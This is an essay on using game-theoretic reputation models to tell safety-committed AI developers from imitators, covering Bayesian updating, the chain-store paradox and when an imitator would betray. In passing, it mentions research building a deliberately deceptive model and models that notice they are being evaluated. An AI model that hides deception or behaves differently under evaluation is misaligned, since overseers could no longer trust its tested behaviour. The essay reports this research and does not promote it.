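# Telling a safety-committed AI developer from an imitator: what reputation models predict

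## Safety-first developers and their hidden motives

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at the limit of what current technology can do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A foundation model learns from a broad body of data and adapts to many tasks. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

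Some AI developers say they put safety first. They promise to accept sacrifices such as slower releases or lost sales to lower the chance that their models do serious harm. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer means it, because an insincere developer can act just like a sincere one for as long as it benefits from doing so. Economists have had formal models of this situation since 1982, when Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, worked out how a player with no commitment benefits from acting as if it had one.

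### What a safety-first developer shows

A company that presents itself as safety-first typically publishes a policy that names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the steps it will take if it finds them. It sets up governance that is supposed to keep profit in check. It funds safety research, and its leaders warn the public about the technology they sell. Anthropic is the fullest example, though none of these practices is unique to it.

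SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so having one is weak evidence that a company covered by the law is committed to safety. The frameworks can still differ a good deal in what they promise.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors balance the interests of investors against those of everyone else. OpenAI completed its conversion to the same form in 2025, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic's founding certificate, quoted by Willison (2026), commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the improvement of humanity, and it is hard to think of conduct that would plainly breach such broad wording. Anthropic also has a more unusual Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that will elect four of the seven directors once the company lists its shares. The seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on many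 other matters, according to The Standard's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. That arrangement shields the company from shareholders who want more profit, but it protects safety only if the founders want safety, which is what an outsider is trying to find out.

The safety research is real. In 2023 a reporter for Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* watched the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger plan a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, the company's model, to test whether standard training would remove the deception. It is harder to learn how much a company spends on such work. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in one sample week of July 2026, but its share prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential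 risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

The heads of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slowdown in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*.

### What each audience can grant

Several groups decide whether to trust a developer, and each has something different to give.

Sales are one possible motive for seeking a reputation for safety. A bank that gives a model access to its records has to trust that the model will not leak them, and the trade publication AI Magazine (2026) describes Claude as the lower-risk choice for enterprises and governments that fear the consequences of an AI failure. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the market will reward trustworthy systems. The polling firm Morning Consult found little reward. In its survey, Anthropic's advantage on "trustworthy AI" was slightly negative among business decision-makers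 (−1) and barely positive among IT decision-makers (+1), and about half of the respondents had never used its products. So at the time of the survey, a reputation for safety was not enough by itself to produce sales.

Staff can take their labour elsewhere. Anthropic's founders said they left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. Fortune describes other prominent safety researchers leaving OpenAI after the fight over its board, some to found competitors. These are anecdotes, and nobody has measured how many recruits a safety reputation brings. Employees also matter because they judge the company from inside.

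A reputation for safety has become less necessary for attracting investors. Anthropic raised its first large round, $124 million, in May 2021, with the stated purpose of building AI that people could understand and control. By May 2026 it was raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and growth like that would attract capital even without a reputation for care. Some investors may even prefer a less committed developer. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thinks the company plays down to investors its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

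Regulators can give a developer lighter rules or a say in writing them, and the public can give it patience. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies can earn more trust from both by disclosing their practices than by staying silent. But conduct that wins over one audience can alienate another, even within government. Anthropic opposed the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, and says the US administration then moved to restrict the company's government business.

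Each of these groups also takes a risk. The customer may suffer the leak, the researcher may spend years on a project she would have refused, and the regulator who held back may have left the public unprotected. All of them would like to know the developer's motives before they commit.

### Why the motive stays hidden

Outsiders see what a company releases and publishes, but much less of how it trains its models and uses them internally, and almost nothing of the options it turned down. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual rating of developers' openness, gave an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the whole industry is opaque about its training data and compute, how people use its models, and the effects of that use.

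A company's openness is a doubtful guide to its motives. Among the six companies that Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to first and second. The index changed some of its indicators over that period, but if openness revealed motives, the motives of all four companies would have had to change within two years.

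Outsiders can see even less of how a company uses its models internally. A model used only inside the company draws none of the user reports, outside analysis or press coverage that follow a public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders then learn only what the company chooses to tell them. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data, and neither law provides for an independent check. Even *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, calls its own account of internal safeguards speculative because outsiders lack insight into them.

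A developer's decisions not to do something are the hardest for outsiders to observe. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its cybersecurity capabilities, and the public knows this because Anthropic announced it. A company would get no credit for quietly shelving a model, or blame for considering a precaution and rejecting it.

This does not make secrecy a sign of bad faith. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Brundage grants that outsiders may reasonably doubt that a developer's claims are true or will stay true. He adds that an honest developer struggles to prove its claims because the evidence may expose its security measures, its users' private data or its intellectual property.

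An inspector who could see everything would know what the company had done, but not what it would do if keeping its word required a greater sacrifice. In September 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress. No one disputes these facts, but a doubter sees the essay as talk that required no sacrifice. A defender replies that one company slowing down alone would only hand the lead to its rivals, and Zvi reads the prospectus as ruling out any slowdown that the rest of the industry does not join. Both someone who sincerely cares about safety and someone looking for an excuse could take that position.

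### The two types

Reputation models represent a developer's private motives as its *type*, which the developer knows and outsiders do not. A *committed* developer keeps its safety promises even when it would gain by breaking them, while an *opportunistic* developer, or imitator, keeps them only as long as it benefits from doing so. A developer *honours* trust when it does what it promised and accepts the sacrifice this requires, and *betrays* trust when it drops the promised conduct and takes the gain.

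In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised to run a round of tests before each release, and skipping them would get a model out a month early, which is worth $100 million. An opportunistic developer weighs that sum against what it would lose later in sales, staff and goodwill. It runs the tests if it expects to lose $300 million and skips them if it expects to lose $50 million. A committed developer runs the tests in both situations because it values keeping its word, for its own sake, at more than $100 million.

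The definition doesn't depend on the source of that private cost, which might be conscience, pride, or a founder's fear of dying from her own product. An opportunistic developer may sincerely like safety, but not enough to make the sacrifice it requires. The types describe payoffs, so calling a company opportunistic in this sense doesn't accuse it of wrongdoing.

Real companies don't fit these types exactly. Most people would break a promise for enough money, so a developer that would keep its promises whatever the stakes is an idealisation. A company with mixed motives may be committed when $100 million is at stake and opportunistic when $100 billion is. The simplest models also assume that a company's type never changes, but it arguably can when the people who run the company change, and OpenAI's safety-minded directors have left its board.

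### Commitment is not competence

A developer committed to safety can still build something dangerous, because its tests may be poor or may miss a fault even when done carefully. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that it is less able to assess the safety of models that notice they are being evaluated. It also says there that some abilities may be discovered only after release, which The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) highlights. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical commentary, stresses the company's warning that it cannot assure investors it will achieve its purpose. That warning is weak evidence about motive, since a sincere company could not guarantee the outcome either.

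A sincere commitment to safety can also lead to bad results. In 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom its safety-minded members did not trust to lead a safe company. He returned within days, and those members lost their seats. A paper covered by Fortune argues that they harmed investors and set back the mission they were there to protect.

An imitator can be careful for years, hire excellent engineers and release models that harm nobody, because doing so is profitable. Its safety record may be better than that of a committed but less competent rival. An accident is therefore mainly evidence about competence. It is also evidence about motive if the developer had promised a precaution that would have prevented the accident and dropped it for gain.

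### Updating on what a developer does

An observer starts with some probability that the developer is committed. This is the *prior*. After seeing the developer act, she revises it, and the revised figure is the *posterior*, which then serves as the prior for whatever she sees next. In the reputation models this running probability simply *is* the developer's reputation, written *p*. Bayes' rule gives the revision:

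new *p* = *p* × *a* ÷ [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*]

Here *a* is the chance that a committed developer would act as this one did, and *b* is the chance that an opportunistic one would.

Suppose that a developer delays a release after finding a fault, and that of 100 developers in its position, 30 are committed to safety and 70 are opportunistic. The prior probability that it is committed is then 30%. If 90% of the committed developers would delay, and 60% of the opportunistic ones would too because a faulty product is bad for business, then 27 committed and 42 opportunistic developers delay. Since 27 of these 69 are committed, the posterior probability is 39%, so the delay has improved the developer's reputation only slightly.

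The posterior depends mostly on *b*, the share of opportunistic developers who would have delayed. If *b* is 10%, 7 of them delay alongside the 27 sincere developers, and the posterior rises to 79%. If *b* is 90%, the posterior stays at 30% and the observer has learned nothing, however expensive the delay was. Judging an action therefore requires asking how likely an imitator is to take it, as well as whether it fits a sincere developer.

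Nobody knows the true prior, because there is no record of developers' motives. Two observers can start far apart and continue to disagree about *p*. But if they agree on *a* and *b*, they must also agree on how much the evidence should shift the odds. In the first version of the example, the delay multiplies the odds of commitment by 1.5 for every observer.

### Pooling and separating

A new housemate on a trial month in a shared flat might clean the kitchen because a dirty one bothers him, or because he wants his name on the lease. Both types clean during the trial, so the others learn nothing about his type from the clean kitchen, and the probability they assign to each type doesn't change. This is called *pooling*. Once he has signed the lease, the second type stops cleaning. The types are now *separating*, and the others can tell from his conduct which type he is, but only after they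 have given him the room.

There is a case in between. The second sort might clean in some weeks of the trial and skip others, when he is tired and thinks that he can get away with it. Behaviour is then *partly separating*. Each clean week makes it somewhat more likely that the housemate minds the dirt, without settling the matter, and a skipped week gives him away if the first sort never skips. (In life the first sort sometimes has flu, and a fair housemate allows for that.)

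Committed and opportunistic developers can both take the same action at one time (pooling), while only one type takes it at another (separating), depending on what they must give up to take it and what is at stake. When the heads of four rival companies called for a slowdown in the same month, observers could not tell from the call which of them were committed. They might all be committed, all opportunistic, or some of each.

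An observer judging a developer has to start by solving the model, because until she knows how a far-sighted imitator would behave, she has no basis for choosing *b*. The solution also predicts when an imitator would stop imitating, so she can judge how much a clean record so far is worth. She can then examine the actions that developers offer as proof and ask whether an imitator would also have found each one worth taking. Only then can she weigh the public record of promises kept, weakened and broken. If that record doesn't separate the two types, the tests need improving, starting with those for the conduct that outsiders see least.

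## Setting up and solving the imitation model

Economists built the reputation models of 1982 to explain price wars. The models start from a puzzle about a chain of shops. The solution is easiest to follow in that setting, so we explain it there before applying it to an AI developer.

### The chain-store paradox

A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one local rival is deciding whether to open a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another, and each can see what happened to those before it. When a rival enters, the chain can fight by cutting its prices, which hurts both shops, or it can share the market. Sharing always earns the chain more in that town. Most people would still advise the chain to fight the first few rivals to deter the rest.

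Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, found that game theory recommends the opposite. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* sets out the argument step by step, working backwards from the last town. In town 20 the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares, whatever it did before. The rival there knows this and enters. In town 19 a fight could be profitable only by scaring off the rival in town 20, who will enter regardless, so the chain shares in town 19 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain shares in all 20. Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game theory.

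An AI developer that everyone knew to be opportunistic would be in the same position. Suppose it will release ten models, and customers decide before each release whether to rely on its safety promises. It would break its promises on the tenth, because it would have no later sales to lose. Customers would therefore refuse the tenth model, so the developer would gain nothing by keeping its promises on the ninth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier release, back to the first, so no customer would ever rely on it.

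The argument works only if everyone is certain of the chain's motives. Real rivals who had watched the chain fight in 19 towns would start to doubt their beliefs about those motives, but rivals who were certain would still expect it to share in the twentieth, because no amount of fighting could change their minds.

### A small doubt about the incumbent

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, let them wonder. In their version the rivals think it possible, though perhaps very unlikely, that the incumbent actually enjoys a fight. They call this type strong and the ordinary type weak. These are the payoffs in each town, where *a* is greater than 1 and *b* lies between 0 and 1:

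| What happens | Rival | Weak incumbent | Strong incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| Rival enters, incumbent shares | *b* | 0 | −1 |
| Rival enters, incumbent fights | *b* − 1 | −1 | 0 |

A rival that enters gets *b* if the incumbent shares and *b* − 1 if it fights, so entering is worth, on average, *b* minus the chance of a fight. With *b* = 0.5, the rival should stay out if a fight is more likely than not.

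Let *n* be the number of towns left, including the present one, and let *p* be the probability that the rivals give to the incumbent being strong. Kreps and Wilson found an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing, with these rules:

- A rival stays out if *p* is above *b*ⁿ and enters if *p* is below it. If the two are equal, it stays out with probability 1/*a*.
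- A strong incumbent fights every rival that enters.
- A weak incumbent shares in the last town. Before that, it fights for certain if *p* is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹. Otherwise it fights with probability *p*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹) ÷ [(1 − *p*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹].
- If the incumbent ever shares, *p* falls to 0 and stays there. If it fights, *p* rises to *b*ⁿ⁻¹, or stays put if it was already higher. If nobody enters, nobody learns anything and *p* doesn't change.

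The threshold *b*ⁿ shrinks quickly as *n* grows. With *b* = 0.5, it is 0.5 in the last town, 0.25 with two towns left and below 0.001 with ten left. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent is strong is therefore enough to keep every rival out while more than ten towns remain. If a rival did enter then, a weak incumbent would certainly fight. Sharing even once would save it 1 but reveal that it is weak, so every later rival would enter and it would lose *a* in each of those towns.

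Kreps and Wilson needed one extra condition to show that the players must behave this way. Seeing more fights must never make a rival think the incumbent less likely to be strong. Without this condition, there is another equilibrium in which both types share because rivals would read a fight as a sign of weakness. The AI counterpart would be an audience that took every safety precaution as proof of insincerity, so that even sincere developers stopped taking precautions. Kreps and Wilson dismiss such beliefs as not very sensible. It is fair to assume that most audiences don't hold them, though some of a company's critics might.

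Economists had asked what an incumbent could build in advance, such as spare factory capacity, to make fighting profitable. Kreps and Wilson also point out that in a repeated game, such visible preparations only have to make a fight possible and make it look more likely to be worthwhile. Another of their examples is closer to a developer's promise of restraint. Buyers will pay more for a durable machine if they believe its maker cannot flood the market later, so a maker with plenty of capacity gains by appearing to have little.

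### Fixed habits and open secrets

In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, published in the same journal issue, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) derived the same pattern from a different kind of doubt. Their incumbent always loses money by fighting, but its rivals cannot rule out that it follows a fixed rule, fighting either everyone or no one, without calculating. A founder who keeps her promises out of habit, and never works out what she gives up by keeping them, fits this version better than the one with private enjoyment.

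Milgrom and Roberts also let the cost of a fight differ between incumbents, with each incumbent knowing only its own. This removes the weak type's odd-looking randomisation. Each incumbent has a definite point at which it would stop fighting, and those with the highest costs stop first. Outsiders cannot see these costs, so they can still only assign probabilities to what an incumbent will do. Similarly, "honours with probability 0.4" can mean that four in ten imitators are certain to honour and the other six are certain not to.

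With these changes, Milgrom and Roberts proved that there is only one equilibrium of the kind both papers study. They also put a limit on how many rivals will ever test an incumbent that always fights. In their example, even the keenest rival can earn elsewhere three-quarters of what it would earn from unopposed entry. If rivals think there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent follows the always-fight rule, at most 4 will enter, however many towns there are. The limit is 9 at one in a million and 14 at one in a billion. Imitation can therefore work even when the audience thinks the committed type is very unlikely.

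Their main finding about incentives is that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it. An incumbent with many towns ahead of it will bear heavier losses to protect its reputation than one with few. They expected this to hold well beyond price wars, including in product quality, auditing and bond ratings.

In an appendix they treat an incumbent whose weakness is an open secret. There are two rivals, whom we can call Ann and Bob, and Ann moves first. A fight costs the incumbent 0.2, and having a town to itself earns it 1. A rival gets 0.8 by staying out, 1 by entering unopposed and 0 if it meets a fight. Three situations are equally likely:

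- The incumbent is a true fighter, and Bob is unsure of this.
- The incumbent is weak, and Bob is unsure of this.
- The incumbent is weak, and Bob knows it.

Ann always knows which situation they are in. The incumbent knows its own type, but it can't tell how much Bob knows.

Suppose they are in the third situation, so all three know the incumbent is weak. If Ann enters, the incumbent will fight her anyway. As far as it can tell, there is an even chance that Bob is unsure, in which case a fight would keep him out and earn it 1. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average, whereas sharing would reveal its weakness and earn nothing. Ann can work this out, so she stays out even though she knows the incumbent is weak and it knows that she knows.

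Cynicism therefore doesn't end imitation. Every journalist and customer may privately believe that a developer is faking its concern for safety, but if the developer thinks some of them are still unsure, it has a reason to keep behaving well, and the cynics can rely on it for now. Selten's unravelling requires *common knowledge* of the developer's type, meaning that everyone knows the type, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. No real company's reputation is likely to meet that requirement.

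### Replacing the fight with a promise

The model applies to an AI developer if a kept promise replaces the fight. At each stage the audience decides whether to trust the developer, and if it does, the developer honours or betrays that trust. Kreps and Wilson expected their analysis to apply to a firm's reputation for its product. They did not work out this trust game, but their argument applies to it with different payoffs.

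The audience gets nothing if it stays away, gains if the developer honours its trust and loses if the developer betrays it. It should trust the developer at a single stage only if the chance of honour is at least *r*, the *risk threshold*:

*r* = loss from betrayal ÷ (loss from betrayal + gain from honoured trust)

If a hospital would gain $1 million by using a model whose developer had kept its promises, and lose $1 million by using one whose developer had not, its *r* is 0.5. If it would lose $9 million instead, its *r* is 0.9, and it needs to be 90% sure that the developer has kept its promises before using the model.

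The developer also gets nothing if the audience stays away. An imitator gets 1 for honouring trust and *B* for betraying it. *B*, the *temptation ratio*, is greater than 1, since otherwise the imitator would have no reason to betray. A committed developer always honours trust. For now, every stage has the same stakes, and future payoffs count as much as present ones.

With one stage left, the imitator betrays, because *B* is more than 1 and its reputation has no further use. The chance of honour is then *p*, the developer's reputation, so the audience trusts if *p* is at least *r*.

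Suppose two stages are left and *p* is below *r*. If every imitator honoured its promise, the audience would learn nothing, so *p* would stay too low for the last stage and the imitator would have earned 1 when it could have had *B* by betraying. If every imitator betrayed, an honoured promise would prove commitment, so an imitator could honour now, collect 1, and betray for *B* at the end. Neither can be an equilibrium, so some imitators must honour while others betray. The proportion that honour must be the one at which an honoured promise raises *p* to exactly *r*.

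Bayes' rule then gives the overall chance that the developer honours its promise. Committed developers always honour, so after an honoured promise the new reputation is *p* divided by that chance. For the new reputation to equal *r*, the chance must be *p*/*r*. The audience trusts now if the chance is at least *r*, that is, if *p* is at least *r*².

The same reasoning applies to earlier stages. With three stages left, an honoured promise must raise the reputation to *r*², so the chance of honour is *p*/*r*² and the audience trusts if *p* is at least *r*³. In general, **the audience trusts with *n* stages left if *p* is at least *r*ⁿ**. An imitator honours for certain if *p* is at least *r*ⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise with probability *p*(1 − *r*ⁿ⁻¹) ÷ [(1 − *p*)*r*ⁿ⁻¹]. The trust threshold and the imitator's probability of honouring are Kreps and Wilson's entry threshold and corresponding formula,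 with *r* in place of *b*.

### A distrusted developer gets no test

Doubt has different effects in the two games. A rival that doubts the incumbent enters, which gives the incumbent a chance to fight and win back its reputation. An audience that doubts a developer stays away, so the developer has no trust to honour and its reputation doesn't change. Because the threshold *r*ⁿ also rises as the stages run out, an audience that refuses to trust a developer now will refuse at every later stage too.

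Suppose that *r* is 0.5, the developer's reputation is 0.1 and three stages are left. The threshold is 0.125, so the audience refuses at all three stages, and a developer that would have honoured all three promises never gets to show it. In the chain-store game with the same numbers, the rival enters, and an incumbent that fights raises its reputation to 0.25.

Even a patient audience would gain nothing by trusting the developer anyway, as an experiment. It would lose on average by trusting the developer today, and a pass would not lead to later gains that made up for the loss. Enough imitators would honour the trust that a pass would only raise the developer's reputation to the level at which trusting it again is worth nothing on average.

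Real developers have a better chance of showing their type than the developer in the model, because they have more than one audience. A bank that refuses to buy can still watch how the developer treats the customers who did. A young company that nobody trusts yet is closer to the model and would need some other way to show its type.

### A worked example

This example uses *r* = 0.5 and a starting reputation of 0.1, the numbers Kreps and Wilson use in their illustration. It has 1,000 developers, 100 committed and 900 imitators, and each faces 20 stages. The table tracks the developers that the audience continues to trust.

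| Stages left | Imitators that have not yet betrayed | Chance that an imitator honours | Reputation before | Reputation after honouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 5 | 900 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 900 | 0.78 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 700 | 0.43 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

All 1,000 developers honour for the first 16 stages. With four stages left, the reputation of 0.1 is still above the threshold for trust, which is 0.0625, but it is below the next stage's threshold of 0.125. At this point 200 imitators betray. The other 700 honour, as do the 100 committed developers, so 100 of the 800 developers with clean records are committed, and a clean record now gives a reputation of 0.125. Another 400 imitators betray at the next stage and 200 at the one after that. The remaining 100 imitators, one in nine, reach the last stage with a clean record and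 betray there.

If *B* is 2, an imitator earns 1 in each of the first 16 stages and expects to earn 2 from the remainder, for an expected total of 18. Betraying at the first opportunity would have earned it only 2.

The committed developers do less well at the end. With three, two and one stages left, exactly half of the developers with clean records are about to honour, and since *r* is 0.5 the audience is indifferent between trusting and refusing. In equilibrium it trusts with probability 1 − 1/*B* each time. This is the only probability that makes the imitator indifferent between taking *B* now and taking 1 now and *B* later if the audience trusts it again. With *B* = 2 the audience trusts with probability one half at each of the three stages, so only one committed developer in eight keeps its trust to the end, even though none of them has broken a promise.

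The chain-store version with the same numbers differs slightly. With four towns left, the rival stays out, so nobody sees how the incumbent would have behaved, and its reputation is still 0.1 when three are left. The next rival enters, and a weak incumbent fights with probability one third. If it fights, its reputation jumps to 0.25. A trusted developer shows its conduct at every stage, so its reputation starts to change one stage earlier and rises in smaller steps.

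### What the early record is worth

In the first 16 stages of the example the two types pool, meaning that both honour every promise, so 16 honoured promises in a row don't make the developer any more likely to be the committed type. If the game had 1,000 stages, the same would be true of the first 996.

She would still be right to trust the developer. The chance that it will honour its next promise is separate from the chance that it is committed, and in the model the two move in opposite directions. Early on, the developer is 10% likely to be committed and 100% likely to honour its next promise. At the last stage, a developer with a clean record is 50% likely to be committed but only 50% likely to honour its next promise.

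A customer who wants a model that works as promised this year can learn a lot from a clean record, because it suggests the developer still finds it worthwhile to behave well. The same record is much less informative for a regulator who wants to know what the company would do with a far more valuable and dangerous system.

Milgrom and Roberts allow for an incumbent that never fights, and a single fight rules that type out. Some AI developers may similarly be too careless or impatient to keep a promise, even when keeping it would benefit them in the long run. Early good conduct helps outsiders tell these developers from the rest. But it doesn't help them tell a committed developer from a patient imitator, which is the type they should worry about.

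### From general theory to AI developers

Much of the recent formal work on trust in AI developers uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever strategy has been earning the highest payoff. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users and developers meet repeatedly, and each check of whether the product was safe lowers the user's payoff. One user strategy is to check every time until the developer has been safe for several rounds in a row (three in the simulations), and only occasionally after that (a quarter of the time). An imitator of the 1982 kind would exploit such a user by behaving safely for three rounds and then cheating. But the model has no imitators, because each developer is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round.

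Bashir and colleagues simulated the effect of checking costs when the penalty for unsafe products was only a fifth of the extra cost of making them safe. When checking cost little, developers still settled on safety. When it cost as much as safety, they swung back and forth between safe and unsafe. When it cost twice as much as safety, users stopped checking, developers exploited them and adoption collapsed. If unsafe AI does users net harm, it is also stable for nobody to adopt AI and for developers to neglect safety. This resembles the position of a distrusted developer, except that the whole industry is stuck in it.

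Other models treat reputation as a penalty rather than as a belief about motives, or leave it out. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, by Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), the press damages the reputation of developers that misbehave. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that the company supplying an AI model suffers no direct loss of reputation from accidents, because the firms that build on the model also affect how safe it is. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models playing developers, regulators and users were less trusting and more inclined to defect than the players in standard theory.

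Some recent work on AI is closer to the 1982 models, but it is about someone other than the developer. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which cites Kreps and Wilson, studies strategic miscalibration when people delegate tasks to AI. If users can observe an AI agent's performance only by giving it a task, an agent that nobody trusts never gets tested, and the same is true of a distrusted developer. In *Tempting the Agent* (2026), agents can sacrifice their reputation for a one-off gain. Their standing depends on a score and the depth of the record behind it, and misconduct may damage the score alone or erase both. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is developing powerful AI and is privately either restrained or aggressive towards a rival. The state can send a costly signal beforehand, but it has no long record of kept promises for the rival to judge.

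*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) deals with developers and defines a signal as anything observable that carries information about a company, including press releases. This definition helps in listing possible evidence, but not in predicting how long an imitator would keep up the act. There still seems to be no solved model in which an AI developer's safety type is hidden and its audience updates on its record.

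Predictions about AI companies from the 1982 results are therefore inferences from general theory. Kreps and Wilson proved their theorem for incumbents and rivals, and the *r*ⁿ rule follows from it by changing the payoffs. No theorem supports the further judgement that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind is in a position much like the developer's in the trust game.

The model differs from the situation of real AI developers in several ways. Its players know how many stages are left, which no AI company does. Removing the last stage doesn't help much, because Milgrom and Roberts found that a game without an end has a vast number of equilibria, including one in which the incumbent fights every rival and one in which it never fights. The model's audience also sees every betrayal at once, whereas outsiders see little of what a developer does internally. An imitator that can betray in secret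 doesn't need to wait for the last few stages. The model's players also have only two actions, while a real company can weaken a promise a little at a time. Kreps and Wilson admit that they built their model so that a single slip destroys a reputation, and that this makes reputation more powerful.

Regulators fit the model less well than customers do, because a regulator deals with the same company for years and has its own reputation for being willing to punish to protect. Kreps and Wilson solved a version of their game in which each side has private information about itself. The game becomes one of chicken, where each side accepts losses in the hope that the other will give way first, and a weak player always gives way in the end. When only one side expects to play many rounds, the other has little reason to bluff. Imitation should therefore be easiest with an audience that keeps changing,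 such as new customers and new recruits.

Kreps and Wilson worried most about the small doubt itself. They suspected that an analyst could get almost any result by choosing it cleverly, and they warned that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this". Milgrom and Roberts offer some reassurance, because their equilibrium keeps its general shape if the rivals also allow for incumbents that fight until some set number of towns remain and then never again. But all these types differ only in when they fight. A developer might sincerely put safety first and still break a promise because it had come to believe that keeping it would make the world more dangerous. That developer would be neither committed in the model's sense nor an imitator, but an audience that reasoned like the rivals in the model would take it for an imitator as soon as it broke the promise.

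## Predicting when an imitator will stop

When the stakes are equal at every stage, an imitator keeps its promises until a few stages before the end. Stakes in the AI industry are far from equal, because a new model can earn many times what the last one did. An imitator that expects its next model to be worth twice as much as the present one has a strong reason to keep its promises now, since betraying today would remove the chance of a bigger betrayal later. For this reason, the obvious guess that an imitator will behave well until the stakes rise is wrong on its most natural reading, and it is also too vague to use.

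### The timing rule

Let *s* be the stakes of the present stage and *s′* those of the next. An imitator that has the audience's trust earns *s* by honouring it and *Bs* by betraying it, where *B* is the temptation ratio. After a betrayal, nobody trusts the imitator again. The *discount factor*, β, is the present value of one unit of payoff received a stage later. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there is no next stage.

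If the imitator betrays now, it earns *Bs*. If it honours now and betrays at the next stage, it earns *s* and then *Bs′*, which together are worth *s* + β*Bs′* today. It prefers to betray now if *Bs* is the larger amount, which is the same as:

*s′* ÷ *s* < (*B* − 1) ÷ (β*B*)

With *B* = 3 and β = 0.9, the cut-off on the right is 0.74, so this imitator waits unless it expects the stakes to fall by more than about a quarter. The table shows its total payoff, valued at the start, from betraying at each of four stages.

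| Stakes at the four stages | Betray at stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 3 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 23.5 |
| 1, 2, 12, 4 | 3 | 6.4 | 32.0 | 21.3 |

When the stakes keep doubling, the imitator does best by waiting until the last stage to betray. When they peak at 12 in the third stage and then drop to 4, the ratio of the next stage's stakes to the current stage's is 0.33, and the imitator betrays in the third stage. Growing stakes therefore prolong imitation until they reach an expected peak.

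The rule compares only two neighbouring stages, so it can mislead if the stakes dip and then recover. With stakes of 10, 5 and 100, the imitator would rather betray at the first stage than at the second, but it does far better by waiting for the third. An imitator therefore has no reason to stop imitating because of a slump it believes is temporary.

Expected future stakes matter as much as present ones. If an imitator facing stakes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 reaches the third stage and learns that the last will be worth 2 instead of 8, it betrays at once, although the third stage is still worth 4. It would also betray if the third stage unexpectedly became worth 40. "Until the stakes rise" accurately describes only the second case, in which the present stage gains value compared with the future.

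The cut-off also depends on how tempted and how patient the imitator is:

| Temptation ratio | Cut-off with β = 0.9 | Cut-off with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *B* = 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| *B* = 3 | 0.74 | 1.33 |
| *B* = 10 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

The cut-off never exceeds 1/β, however large the temptation. If β is 0.9, stakes that grow by more than about 11% per stage are enough to keep even a very strongly tempted imitator honest for another stage, provided the audience will still trust it then.

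Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times its revenue a year earlier. Revenue is a rough measure of what a developer has at stake, because the stakes depend on the growth it expects, which outsiders can only guess at. But any developer that expects to keep growing at even a small fraction of that pace has a selfish reason to protect its reputation, so its good conduct during such a boom is weak evidence that it is committed to safety.

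### Earlier work on cashing in

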